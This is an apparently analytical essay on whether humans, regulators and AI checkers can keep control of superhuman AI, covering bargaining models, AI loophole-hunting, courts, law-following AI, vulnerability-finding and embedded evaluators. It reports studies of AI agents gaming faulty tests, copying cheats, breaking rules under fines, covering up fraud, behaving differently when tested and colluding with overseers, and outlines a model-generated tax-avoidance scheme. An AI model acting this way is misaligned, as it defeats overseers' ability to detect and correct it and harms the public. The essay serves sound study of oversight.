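- The *sustaining share* is the share of resources that humans need to keep their labour, institutions and infrastructure working.
- The *baseline share* is the share that leaves humans as well off as they were before AI.

Before AI, humans had all the resources. If AI makes each unit of resources *s* times as productive in human hands, humans need only 1/*s* of the resources to be as well off as before. This baseline share is 0.2 when *s* = 5.

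Suppose first that the AI doesn't care about humans. If it gives them at least the sustaining share, it works at full productivity with whatever is left. If it keeps everything, it has more resources but loses the human help. Giving humans a share *x* is therefore worthwhile only if

1 − *x* > independence

An AI with an independence of 0.7 would give up at most 30 per cent of the resources to keep human help. One with an independence of 0.9 would give up at most 10 per cent. For exchange to leave both sides better off, the AI must be willing to give more than humans need both to keep working and to regain their old standard of living:

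independence < 1 − (the larger of the sustaining share and the baseline share)

If the sustaining share is 0.1 and the baseline share is 0.2, independence has to be below 0.8. Comparative advantage guarantees only that human help is worth something, which keeps independence below 1. At 0.9, humans could be useful and still end up poorer than they were before AI.

Even below 0.8, humans may not get a good deal. Bargaining guarantees them only what they would have if talks broke down, which could be less than they had before AI. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would pay them just enough to keep them working. With a sustaining share of 0.1 and *s* = 5, Mohseni's formula puts human welfare at about 62 per cent of its earlier level, assuming a breakdown would leave humans no better off than that.

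Competition between AI systems would raise the price humans get for their help, but only up to the value of that help. If several groups of humans can supply the same thing, they undercut each other until none of them gains from the deal. Leverage therefore belongs to whoever controls something the AI can't get elsewhere. In one of Mohseni's examples, the 5 per cent of people who control computing stay above their baseline without any goodwill from the AI until its independence passes 0.92. The other 95 per cent need its goodwill at a much lower level of independence, partly because Mohseni assumes they have less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict.

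### When the AI no longer needs anyone

When an AI's independence is 1, humans have nothing to sell it, but they may still be able to do damage. Mohseni measures this potential damage as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources. An AI that doesn't care about humans will give them the baseline share of 0.2 only if that fraction is above 0.2. If the AI still depends on humans a little, they have leverage from both its dependence and the damage they could do. For example, with an independence of 0.9 and potential damage of 0.15, it would give them up to 25 per cent.

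The same damage matters less to a more productive AI. Suppose humans can destroy 30 units of output. An AI that could produce 100 units would lose 30 per cent of its output, but one that could produce 1,000 would lose only 3 per cent. An arrangement that rests entirely on threats also isn't mutually beneficial, because the AI would be better off without humans.

Without enough leverage, humans stay above their baseline only if the AI cares about them. If the AI's goals are insatiable, the care required grows with its capability, because it could do more with each unit of resources it leaves to humans. Some AI systems may also care less than others. If systems that keep more resources spread faster, these selfish ones will spread unless the expected penalty is at least as large as the share that caring systems give away. Suppose caring systems give humans 20 per cent of their resources, and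 monitors catch half of the selfish systems and confiscate 30 per cent of the resources of those caught. The expected penalty is only 15 per cent, so the selfish systems spread.

Mohseni also tested the model on 16,384 combinations of assumptions. A mutually beneficial exchange was possible in 62 per cent of them, but bargaining produced one in only 37 per cent. The gap comes from the AI's bargaining power. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not probabilities.

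### The assumptions behind the result

The condition for exchange doesn't depend on how capable the AI is. An AI that becomes ten times as productive gains ten times as much from human help, but it would also produce ten times as much alone. Exchange could therefore in principle protect humans from a system that is far smarter than they are, which counts against the claim that only parity can make checks work. But Mohseni assumes that a more capable AI will also need humans less, have more bargaining power and be harder to hurt. If that is right, humans who lose parity will eventually lose their leverage too.

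The assumption that independence will keep rising seems plausible but is not certain. For independence to reach 1, AI would have to do all the work that humans do and run its whole supply chain, including chip factories, and new jobs for humans might keep appearing. But biological partners have sometimes become unnecessary. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria, which had lived inside its ancestors' cells, after it acquired another way to do one of their essential jobs.

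The result also depends on how much humans need. If AI made resources 100 times as productive in human hands, the baseline share would fall from 20 per cent to 1 per cent. The sustaining share of 10 per cent would then set the limit, and exchange could work up to an independence of 0.9. But technology can only reduce the land and energy people need up to a point.

Needing few resources isn't enough to protect humans either. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky compares asking a superintelligence to let sunlight reach the Earth with asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77.18. For a system that had covered the Sun with solar collectors, that sunlight would be about the same fraction of its energy as $77.18 is of Arnault's $170 billion. Arnault would refuse the request, but he pays far larger sums in tax because the state can collect them.

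Mohseni assumes an AI that has a use for every resource humans keep. A system with modest goals might achieve them without using any of those resources. It would no longer trade with humans, but they might be no worse off than before AI. Mohseni accepts this exception but thinks it fails if the system's goals are insatiable.

The loss that humans can impose on an AI system doesn't have to shrink as the system becomes more productive. Cutting the power to every data centre would stop all of its output, whether that was 100 units or 1,000. This leverage grows with the system's output, so it could satisfy Mohseni's condition even at full independence. But the humans who control the power must know when to cut it, and the system must not have found another source or persuaded them to leave it on. A large capability gap would make these conditions harder to meet.

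Humans could also use their leverage early to secure promises about the future. Mohseni considers a case in which humans can still stop the development of a more independent AI. If they expect to be worse off later, they will stop it, even when both sides could have gained from continuing. A binding promise from the AI would prevent this loss. But the promise has to hold after the AI has become much stronger, when it may be able to out-think whoever enforces the promise. Mohseni therefore recommends building the means of enforcement while humans can still stop development.

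## How a superhuman system would stand before regulators and courts

A promise that humans extract from an AI system while they can still stop it is worth little unless they can enforce it later. If today's regulators and courts are the enforcers, they need a rule, and they must detect violations, attribute them, prove them, impose sanctions and revise the rule when necessary. Some of the possible failures in this process require a system far more intelligent than the people checking it, and the parity claim is about these. Others require only speed or many copies, so they could occur much earlier, with systems no cleverer than a good lawyer.

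### Rules with gaps in them

The security researcher Bruce Schneier compares tax law to computer code. Both are long sets of rules containing mistakes, and a tax loophole is an exploitable mistake. In a 2021 passage that Kolt quotes in *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), Schneier imagines giving an AI system the world's financial information, its laws and regulations, and the goal of "maximum profit legally". He expects the system to find many new loopholes, probably including some so far beyond human comprehension that nobody would notice them.

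An AI system needs only speed to find many ordinary loopholes. Suppose tax advisers find 10 a year and the legislature takes three years to close each one, so about 30 are open at any time. If an AI system finds 1,000 a year and the legislature can close only 50, the backlog grows by 950 every year, even if a law student could understand each loophole.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, argue that regulation changes in kind once a system can represent the rules that govern it and find gaps faster than regulators can close them. AI can make policy changes in days that would take an organisation months, and legislation can take years. They don't measure this race, and they also describe something that slows it. The more aggressively a system exploits a pattern, the more reason other people have to change their behaviour,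 which destroys the pattern. A loophole that costs the Treasury $10 billion in its first year will attract attention. A system could avoid notice by taking a little from each of many loopholes.

Legislators don't have to close every loophole separately. With enough judges, courts could deal with a thousand simple ones by using the doctrine against empty transactions, under which Long-Term Capital lost its case. But a judge has to understand a transaction to see that it is empty, so the doctrine would be much less useful against the incomprehensible schemes that Schneier fears.

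### Language models as loophole hunters

*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested two language models on 36 known US tax-avoidance strategies, mostly from the IRS's public list of abusive transactions. The models were given the relevant law, the client's circumstances and the goal, and asked for a strategy, which a tax expert graded. OpenAI's o1-preview produced a fully working strategy in 11 of the 36 cases and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 in 7.

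One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. A taxpayer takes the largest share of a fund, which makes two opposite bets so that one loses whatever the other wins. The fund closes the losing bet first and passes most of the loss to the taxpayer. The other investors then put in more money, so when the fund closes the winning bet, most of the gain goes to them. The taxpayer can deduct a large loss and has little gain to report.

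The models were much worse at recognising bad strategies. Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each known strategy so that the strategy could not work, then asked newer models whether the result was at least legally arguable. The three reasoning models accepted between 12 and 20 of the 36 broken strategies. A firm using these models would still have needed a tax lawyer to pick out the strategies that worked.

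Other early attempts also needed a lot of human help. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) reports that GPT-4o found a known inconsistency in the US tax code with only one of three ways of asking. In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025), Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles exposed a loophole in one worked example, but language models were not good enough at translating the law into formal rules that a computer could search. All of these models are long out of date.

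Models can also find loopholes without being asked to. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them based on real regulations with later corrections removed. They trained an open model with reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a high score. They never told it to look for loopholes. Whenever a plan exploited one, they added a rule against it and continued.

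The trained model rediscovered 61 per cent of the loopholes that real institutions had closed. In an airline ticket simulation that rewarded travellers for arriving cheaply, one plan covered nine of the ten known loopholes, including buying a ticket to a more distant city and getting off at the stopover.

Penalties did little to stop this. When Liu and colleagues multiplied them by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the loopholes. In five simulations, they trained the model for ten times as long, and it kept finding loopholes. Its later plans often reused an old trick but followed the wording of the new rules more closely.

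Training accounts for only part of the 61 per cent. The same model found 54 per cent before training, when Liu and colleagues collected a large number of its plans, and it may already have read about famous loopholes. In simulations set in invented worlds, collecting plans without training found 61 per cent, compared with 52 per cent after training. Another language model judged how well each plan worked, so no real court or airline tested them. Still, the model was not a leading one and was not told to cheat, so finding loopholes doesn't require vast superiority.

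### Harm that nobody recognises

A harm can escape detection just because it is split into many small parts. If a system overcharges 500 million customers by 2 cents each, it gains $10 million and no customer has much reason to complain. Kolt similarly worries about billions of AI agents making rapid decisions that are harmless individually but destructive together. An investigator who added up the effects could understand both problems.

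A harder problem is that investigators of a vastly superior system could have all the records and still see nothing wrong. Stock-option backdating is a mild human example. Simple statistics exposed it, but for years nobody thought to use them. A superhuman system might do harm that humans never think of the right test to detect. The victims would still be poorer or sicker, but they might blame bad luck.

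Current models are usually much easier to catch. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested twelve models as purchasing assistants in a simulated company. An environmental regulation covered purchases above $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. Okamoto and colleagues varied the wording of the rule, the fine and the pressure from managers and coworkers. The most compliant model chose a certified supplier 89.5 per cent of the time and the least compliant 43.5 per cent.

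In 96 per cent of more than 6,000 violations, the model mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning and broke it anyway. Anyone who can read that reasoning can find the violation, but these models had no particular reason to hide it. Kolt warns that superhuman systems might avoid open violations when humans test them and commit hidden ones instead. Many models can already detect when they are being tested, as Volkswagen's software could detect emissions tests.

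### Copies and go-betweens

Kolt describes a start-up whose founder tells AI agents to research a market, design a product and write forecasts for investors, then leaves them to work unsupervised. If the forecasts are fraudulent, the founder can deny asking for fraud, and a court can't convict the agents because they aren't legal persons.

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, goes further and calls it a category mistake to apply legal norms to autonomous AI. This seems too strong. A dog isn't a legal person either, but courts can make its owner pay when it bites someone, and legislators could make whoever runs an AI system pay for the harm it does. Finding that person is a more serious problem. Veitch notes that companies can escape a country's regulators by moving elsewhere, and Trivedi and colleagues add that people can run AI systems through shells that obscure who is accountable.

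If money passes through 40 shell companies in different countries, and each country's authorities take three months to identify the next company, investigators will need ten years to trace it. Creating the companies takes a lot of paperwork but no great intelligence, so an AI system would only have to be cheap and quick to do it.

Investigators often get past such obstacles by persuading an accomplice to talk, but copies of one system may not inform on each other. Rewards and leniency work on people who want money or fear prison. A copy may care about neither, and if it shares the other copies' aims, exposing them would work against its own. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) reports that AI agents covered up fraud and violent crime in tests where a company's interests conflicted with the law. Those agents were protecting a company, so the tests are only indirect evidence about whether copies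 would protect each other.

The system may still need human help. Kolt mentions online platforms that already let AI agents hire people, and these people could go to the police. But someone who signs one form or delivers one parcel may know nothing about the rest of the plan.

### Evidence that no court can assess

Any adversary with a system that writes quickly can file more documents than a court has time to read. The court can respond with page limits, more staff or more time, because people can understand the documents once they read them.

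Expert evidence is a harder problem. Suppose a superhuman system manages a pension fund that loses €2 billion in a week, while a company linked to the system gains about as much. The regulator alleges that the system arranged the loss, and the system's operator submits an analysis that explains every trade as a sensible precaution. Expert witnesses can check the arithmetic, but they cannot tell whether an honest system of the same ability would have made the same trades. India's regulator faces a similar problem with Jane Street, though the experts in that dispute can follow each other's arguments.

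Existing legal standards would also be hard to apply to a superhuman system. Negligence law compares a defendant with a "reasonable person", and most crimes require a guilty mind. Legal scholars have proposed a "reasonable robot" standard for AI, but human judges would struggle to say what a reasonable superhuman system would have done.

A court could put the burden of proof on the operator, who would lose unless the judges understood and accepted an explanation of the system's plan. This would block plans that nobody can explain, including some good ones. It would not protect against a false explanation that the judges found convincing. In criminal cases the burden usually falls on the prosecution, so judges who can't follow the evidence should acquit.

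### What can humans take from it?

Kolt's discussion of sanctions draws on the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who advised people to understand the law by looking at it as a "bad man" would, caring only about the consequences. Humans could threaten to take away the assets of an AI system that thinks this way, ban it from certain activities, alter it or destroy it.

Kolt gives three reasons why such threats may fail:

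- Developers and users may not want to build in sanctions that could cost them business.
- Humans may be unable to disable or destroy a system that is more capable than they are.
- The system's motives may differ so much from those of people and companies that the threats don't deter it.

Of the reasons a threat to shut down the system might fail, only humans' inability to disable it depends on its superior ability. Developers' reluctance to disable it is an ordinary conflict of interest, and even a fairly stupid system could have strange motives. Copying also weakens the threat. If a system runs as 1,000 identical copies, deleting one may reduce its output by only a thousandth, and humans can threaten all the copies only if they know where the copies are.

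Okamoto and colleagues found that fines can make current models less likely to obey a rule. When the instructions stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models always obeyed it. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, seven models obeyed less often. Compliance fell from 100 to 34 per cent for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

Obeying the rule cost an extra $2,400, so by Becker's condition a fine of the same size could at best cancel the saving from breaking it, even if an audit was certain. The fine seems to have made breaking the rule an option to pay for rather than a breach of duty. Economists saw something similar at day-care centres, where more parents collected their children late after the centres started fining them for it.

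Veitch says that autonomous AI is neither motivated by nor susceptible to sanctions. These models did respond to the fine, but the money at stake was the company's. The experiment does not show whether a threat to delete a model would change its behaviour.

### Who writes the next rule?

A slow legal system can recover from early losses by changing the rules, unless the adversary helps to write the new ones. Kolt reports that a Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023 and that the United Arab Emirates plans to do so nationally. Several Claude models also helped to write the constitution that Anthropic uses to guide Claude's behaviour. Kolt worries that an AI system with such influence could weaken the rules that apply to it, for example by drafting lenient regulations for cryptocurrency.

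Human lobbyists try to do the same, but they write at human speed. A system that drafted new rules every night could leave legislators and citizens unsure what the law was. Kolt also expects many legal AI agents to run on the same few underlying models. If one model drafts a law, advises the regulator and represents the regulated company, everyone may overlook a gap that the model misses. Both problems could arise without a superhuman system, but it would take a much more capable one to write a law that seems clear to every human reader but has effects none of them can foresee.

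### Ability is not power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are sceptical that superhuman ability would let a system escape human control. In a 2025 essay, they described AI as a "normal technology" whose effects will probably take decades to spread. They distinguish a system's ability from its power to change the world. People today are born with much the same brains as people thousands of years ago, but they have far more power because they inherited better knowledge and tools.

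Narayanan and Kapoor expect ability to turn into power slowly. Much useful knowledge comes only from acting in the world, and some of that action takes a fixed amount of time. A trial that follows patients for five years takes at least five years, however clever the researcher is. Institutions also control access to money, machines and authority. Narayanan and Kapoor think people would put an AI system in charge of something important only after it had proved reliable in less important work, so a system that misunderstood its instructions would usually fail before it could do much damage.

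This argument is strongest when applied to sanctions. A system needs computing power, bank accounts and contracts, and the people who supply them can stop doing so. Even a clever tax scheme needs a taxpayer to sign the return. Trivedi and colleagues, who are much more worried about AI, also doubt that ability alone can overcome every obstacle. Decades of better modelling have not made financial markets predictable over long periods, because people react to the predictions.

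The argument is weaker for rules. Anyone can read the tax code, and a computer can search it without running experiments. But no one can tell from the text how judges will treat a new scheme. Long-Term Capital claimed its loss for 1997, and a court didn't reject the claim until 2004. So the slowness of gaining real-world knowledge may protect the public from schemes of doubtful legality, but it protects them much less from plainly legal ones.

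A trial period will also miss a system that behaves well only until it is powerful enough to misbehave. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely more on monitoring each system and limiting what it can access than on its good record. That seems sensible, but companies would have to keep the limits even when removing them would be profitable.

### Building respect for law into the system

Some legal scholars would rather have AI systems that want to obey the law. H. L. A. Hart wrote that people who take an *internal point of view* towards the law use its rules as standards for judging their own and others' conduct, whereas Holmes's bad man only predicts what will happen if he breaks them. Kolt suggests that an AI system with Hart's attitude would obey even when nobody could catch it. It might respect a law's purpose as well as its wording.

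In 2025, Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors proposed *law-following AI*, which would refuse illegal orders. They worry about AI agents breaking the law for whoever controls them. A human henchman may refuse a criminal order for fear of prison, or testify about it later, but an AI henchman might do neither. O'Keefe and his co-authors would also change the law to give AI agents legal duties of their own.

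*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *legal alignment* for a wider field of research that includes designing AI systems to follow legal rules, adapting judges' methods of interpretation for cases where the rules are unclear, and using legal concepts to make the systems more reliable. The paper describes democratic law as a more legitimate source of standards than the principles AI companies write for themselves. Designers would still have to decide whose law applies when, say, an American company's system acts for a German user and harms someone in Kenya.

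Experiments suggest that older models often broke the law without meaning to, or without checking. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave seven models 600 ordinary requests that they could carry out legally or illegally under EU law. The models acted legally in 38 to 55 per cent of runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of them, performed about the same when given the text of the relevant laws.

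*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) asked 11 models and a group of people to choose pictures for websites, merchandise and presentations. Each copyrighted picture had a similar free alternative, and the file's copyright notice showed which was which. Given neutral instructions, models and people chose copyrighted pictures about equally often. When both were told to respect copyright, the models were substantially more likely than the people to choose copyrighted pictures.

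Some newer models do much better. *Business Arena* (2026) describes a simulated marketplace that fines AI agents for trading without the required approvals. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 had no penalised violations, while MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750 in fines. But obeying the rules also saved money, so we can't tell from this result whether the better models respected the rules or were just avoiding fines.

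### Law or trust?

A law-following AI would obey the law out of respect for it, without needing detection, proof or sanction. This would preserve the law's rules without preserving the law as a check on the system. If humans could no longer catch or punish the system, they would be relying on its motives, much as the powerless creatures Hume imagined would rely on human kindness.

Respect for law might still be safer to rely on than general goodwill. Public rules give testers something definite to look for, courts can settle what a rule means, and legislatures can change it. But humans would have to distinguish a system that respects the law from one that obeys only when it expects someone to be watching. Kolt thinks it would be hard to build a system with Hart's attitude, and notes that AI agents tend to find shortcuts around whatever researchers measure.

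A system could also obey every existing law and still do serious harm, because legislators wrote those laws for humans. The system Schneier imagines, for example, is instructed to stay within the law. To prevent the harm he fears, a system would have to uphold the purpose of each law, which is harder to specify and test than its wording.

Kolt and colleagues describe legal alignment as a lower bound on acceptable behaviour, and don't want it to replace regulation. Hart's account of human law also combines willing obedience by most people with sanctions against the rest. If most AI systems respected the law, they might help humans restrain the others. But systems built on the same model could share a defect, and then there might be no law-abiding majority.

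## Whether AI working for the checkers restores parity

Regulators, auditors and rival firms can use AI too. If their systems are as capable as those of the firms they check, the capability gap might close, even if both sides' systems far exceed human ability. A beginner at chess has almost no chance against the best program, but a beginner who plays the moves chosen by a second copy of that program can expect to score about half the points.

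A regulator needs more than a good program, though. The proposal works only under several conditions:

- The checker's AI must be about as able as the adversary's and have access to the evidence it needs.
- Its mistakes must be independent, so that it doesn't miss the same things as the adversary's AI or the other checkers' AI.
- It must be loyal to the checker.
- A human with authority must be able to understand its findings and act on them in time.

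Whether AI restores parity between regulators and firms depends partly on how quickly governments buy new systems. If the length of task that models can finish keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a regulator using an 18-month-old model will be five doublings behind, and a firm using the latest model could give its model tasks about 32 times as long. The regulator might offset some of this disadvantage with its power to demand documents. Its disadvantage would be greater when checking AI developers, because they have models that nobody else can buy.

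The last condition would be hard to meet even if both sides had equally capable AI. If the regulator's AI rates a merger plan as dangerous and the company's AI rates it as harmless, a human has to decide which assessment to trust, and judges less capable than the AIs debating have had mixed success at this.

### What checkers use now

Public authorities mostly use AI to decide where to look. The IRS uses machine learning to help choose which large partnerships to audit. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has piloted a tool that searches public contract bids for signs of collusion. The SEC created an AI task force in August 2025 to spread the technology through the agency.

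Published results are scarce and provide little evidence about sophisticated schemes. The US Treasury credited machine learning with helping it recover $1 billion in the 2024 fiscal year by identifying cheque fraud faster. It is unclear from that figure how much older methods would have recovered, and a forged cheque is much simpler than a tax shelter.

Audit firms use AI to read contracts and pick out unusual accounting entries. In June 2025 the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates British auditors, published a review of automated tools at the six largest firms. It found that the firms didn't formally measure how the tools affected audit quality.

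A model that learns from past cases will be best at recognising schemes that resemble them. It might have caught another hedge fund like Long-Term Capital Management, but it would probably have missed stock-option backdating until somebody told it what to look for.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

Software security is the best-documented contest in which both sides have AI. Attackers look for flaws to exploit, and defenders try to find and fix them first. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20 per cent of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026.

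In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives defenders access to its strongest models. Anthropic also searches open-source programs for flaws and reports them to the programs' maintainers, who are often volunteers. The figures below come from Anthropic's public dashboard for 2 November 2026.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
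| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

The reported flaws include 3,225 that Anthropic sent directly to maintainers, some of which may be false alarms. Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the reported flaws.

The security company VulnCheck counts even fewer fixes. Its researcher Patrick Garrity found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic added 11,813 findings between early September and early November, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15.

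Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compares the two counts. Anthropic's 629 includes flaws that maintainers fixed without replying to the report, so it is probably the better estimate. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, and that neither count includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft find and fix in their own products. But by either count, far fewer flaws have been fixed than found.

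The first bottleneck is human review. Outside firms had checked only about 17 per cent of the candidates. In October Anthropic began offering unreviewed reports to projects that asked for them, which moves the reviewing to the maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Poireault writes that of the 34 Stenberg had analysed, 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor.

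Fixing a software flaw takes time even when the report of it is correct. A maintainer has to understand the flaw, change the code without breaking programs that rely on it, and publish a new version, which users then have to install. AI can write a fix quickly, but someone still has to decide whether to trust it.

An attacker needs only one flaw. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of finding each of them. If the maintainers fix 90, the attacker still has about an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one of the other ten (1 − 0.8^10). Equal ability at finding flaws therefore doesn't give the two sides equal chances.

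So far, attackers seem to have made little use of the flaws covered by Anthropic's programme. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. Anthropic's share was about 0.5 per cent of the 93,450 flaws added to the catalogue in 2026 by early November, a total about twice that for the whole of 2025. The low rate of exploitation is reassuring, but it could rise if attackers also get better at turning flaws into working attacks.

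### Would legal loopholes be easier to close?

Closing legal loopholes is probably even slower than repairing software. A maintainer can publish a fix the same day, but a legislature has to debate and vote. People who profit from a loophole will lobby to keep it, which hardly anyone does for a flaw in a program like curl. Legislators also can't test a new tax rule on the economy before passing it, the way maintainers can run a program thousands of times to test a repair.

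The law has some advantages over computer security, however. A computer does whatever its code allows, but courts can disregard transactions that have no economic substance. The state can also recover money years later, as it did from Long-Term Capital, whereas patients can't get their privacy back after an intruder copies a hospital's records.

Legislators could also use AI to look for loopholes in a bill before it becomes law. For example, a finance ministry could ask each of 1,000 copies of a good model to find ways to abuse a proposed tax break, then remove the obvious loopholes. Software companies already test new code this way, but much of the world's software, like most laws, was in use long before such models existed.

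AI would probably help regulators a lot with simple loopholes. But regulators would soon run short of judges and parliamentary time, which better models can't supply. Legislators would also have to want to close the loopholes the AI found.

### When AI agents copy each other

As with the judges in the jury theorem, adding AI checkers helps much less if they all make the same mistakes, which could happen if they copy each other.

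Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how bad behaviour spreads between AI agents in 17 experiments whose plans were registered in advance. The 20,111 agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test. An agent could act honestly, by writing correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code specifically to pass the test, which the instructions prohibited.

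Agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier work. Of those that saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer caught nearly every cheat but did not stop agents from cheating. It approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat, which the record nearly always marked as rejected. They may have cheated anyway because they could still learn from the record how to pass a faulty test that correct code could not pass.

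Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Vaid planted one persistent cheat in each network. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. But when the agents moved on to a second problem, none of them cheated.

These agents did the work rather than audited it, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about AI checkers. An auditor that copies a colleague's wrong verdict is not necessarily cheating. Still, a team of AI auditors with a shared file of approved accounts would resemble Vaid's teams, and the other auditors might learn from one bad approval what they can let through.

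Some of Vaid's other results suggest ways to keep checkers independent. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent. So a regulator could start a new agent for each case and keep agents from seeing each other's verdicts until they had reached their own.

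Warnings also helped. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheat, but 12 did after one warning from an honest agent and 2 did after two. Once the cheat had been marked as accepted in the record, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning.

Using models from different developers might help too. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model, so a regulator can't assume that one developer's models will always resist cheating.

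### Making AI agents check each other

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose using market-like rules to make many AI agents restrain one another. They think general intelligence might first appear in a network of specialised agents rather than a single system. For example, one agent might find a company's accounts, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, to produce a report that none could write alone.

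The proposal would place such agents in a controlled market, separate from the open internet and the real financial system. Each agent would have an unforgeable identity linked to a legal owner, and a tamper-resistant log would record what it did. Agents would build up reputations and put down deposits before doing risky work. If too much changed too quickly, automatic circuit breakers would slow or stop the market.

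Tomašev and colleagues argue that regulating visible transactions between AI agents may be easier than aligning the hidden reasoning of one powerful system. A market in which no agent was far more capable than the others would also have the rough equality that exists among people.

The main objection is that AI agents may collude with the AIs that oversee them. Suppose an agent puts down a deposit of €100,000 for a job in which it could gain €20,000 by cheating, and an AI overseer decides whether it has cheated. If the deposit is all the agent can lose, it will be honest as long as the overseer catches and reports more than 20 per cent of cheating. But an agent that has been caught would pay up to €100,000 for the overseer's silence. A larger deposit deters cheating more but also makes a larger bribe worthwhile. The overseer could be required to put down a deposit as well, but then something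 has to check whether the overseer is reporting honestly.

Collusion doesn't require an explicit deal either. Tomašev and colleagues cite research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high by observing the market, without communicating. More capable systems might make agreements that leave humans out, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect.

Tomašev and colleagues would look for collusion in the pattern of transactions, such as money moving in a circle or supposedly independent agents fixing prices. They would also hide the details of the monitoring from the agents. This should catch familiar kinds of collusion, but it might miss new kinds that the people designing the monitors did not foresee.

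Tomašev and colleagues would supplement the market with safety standards for each agent, continuous monitoring and outside regulation. They expect these layers to protect people well if the layers mostly fail for different reasons. That condition would probably not hold if the same model ran the agents, the monitors and the judges. The researchers also want humans to approve actions that affect the outside world, but accept that a highly capable system might manipulate the reviewers or send them more requests than they could check.

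### Evaluators inside AI companies

Even an AI checker as capable as its adversary needs evidence, and AI companies control most of the evidence about their own models. In autumn 2026, two of them gave outside evaluators access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself.

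Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, desks and access to internal tools similar to the access its own risk assessment teams have, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR can publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. But Anthropic can require METR to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and Anthropic decides what information that covers.

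OpenAI had already let outside groups test early versions of its models before release. In November it announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

METR's access has already given the public information that it would not have learned from Anthropic's own report. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version put the central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk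 of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind these judgements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to say how far they depended on the missing evidence. This is much better than publishing nothing, but readers have to trust METR's judgement because they can't check it as they could a published calculation.

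The blogger SE Gyges doesn't think METR can be a meaningful check on Anthropic, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR (*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). Gyges wrote this in September, before the arrangement began, and METR has since disagreed publicly with Anthropic about the warning threshold. The disagreement is some evidence of independence, but it doesn't answer the objection about authority.

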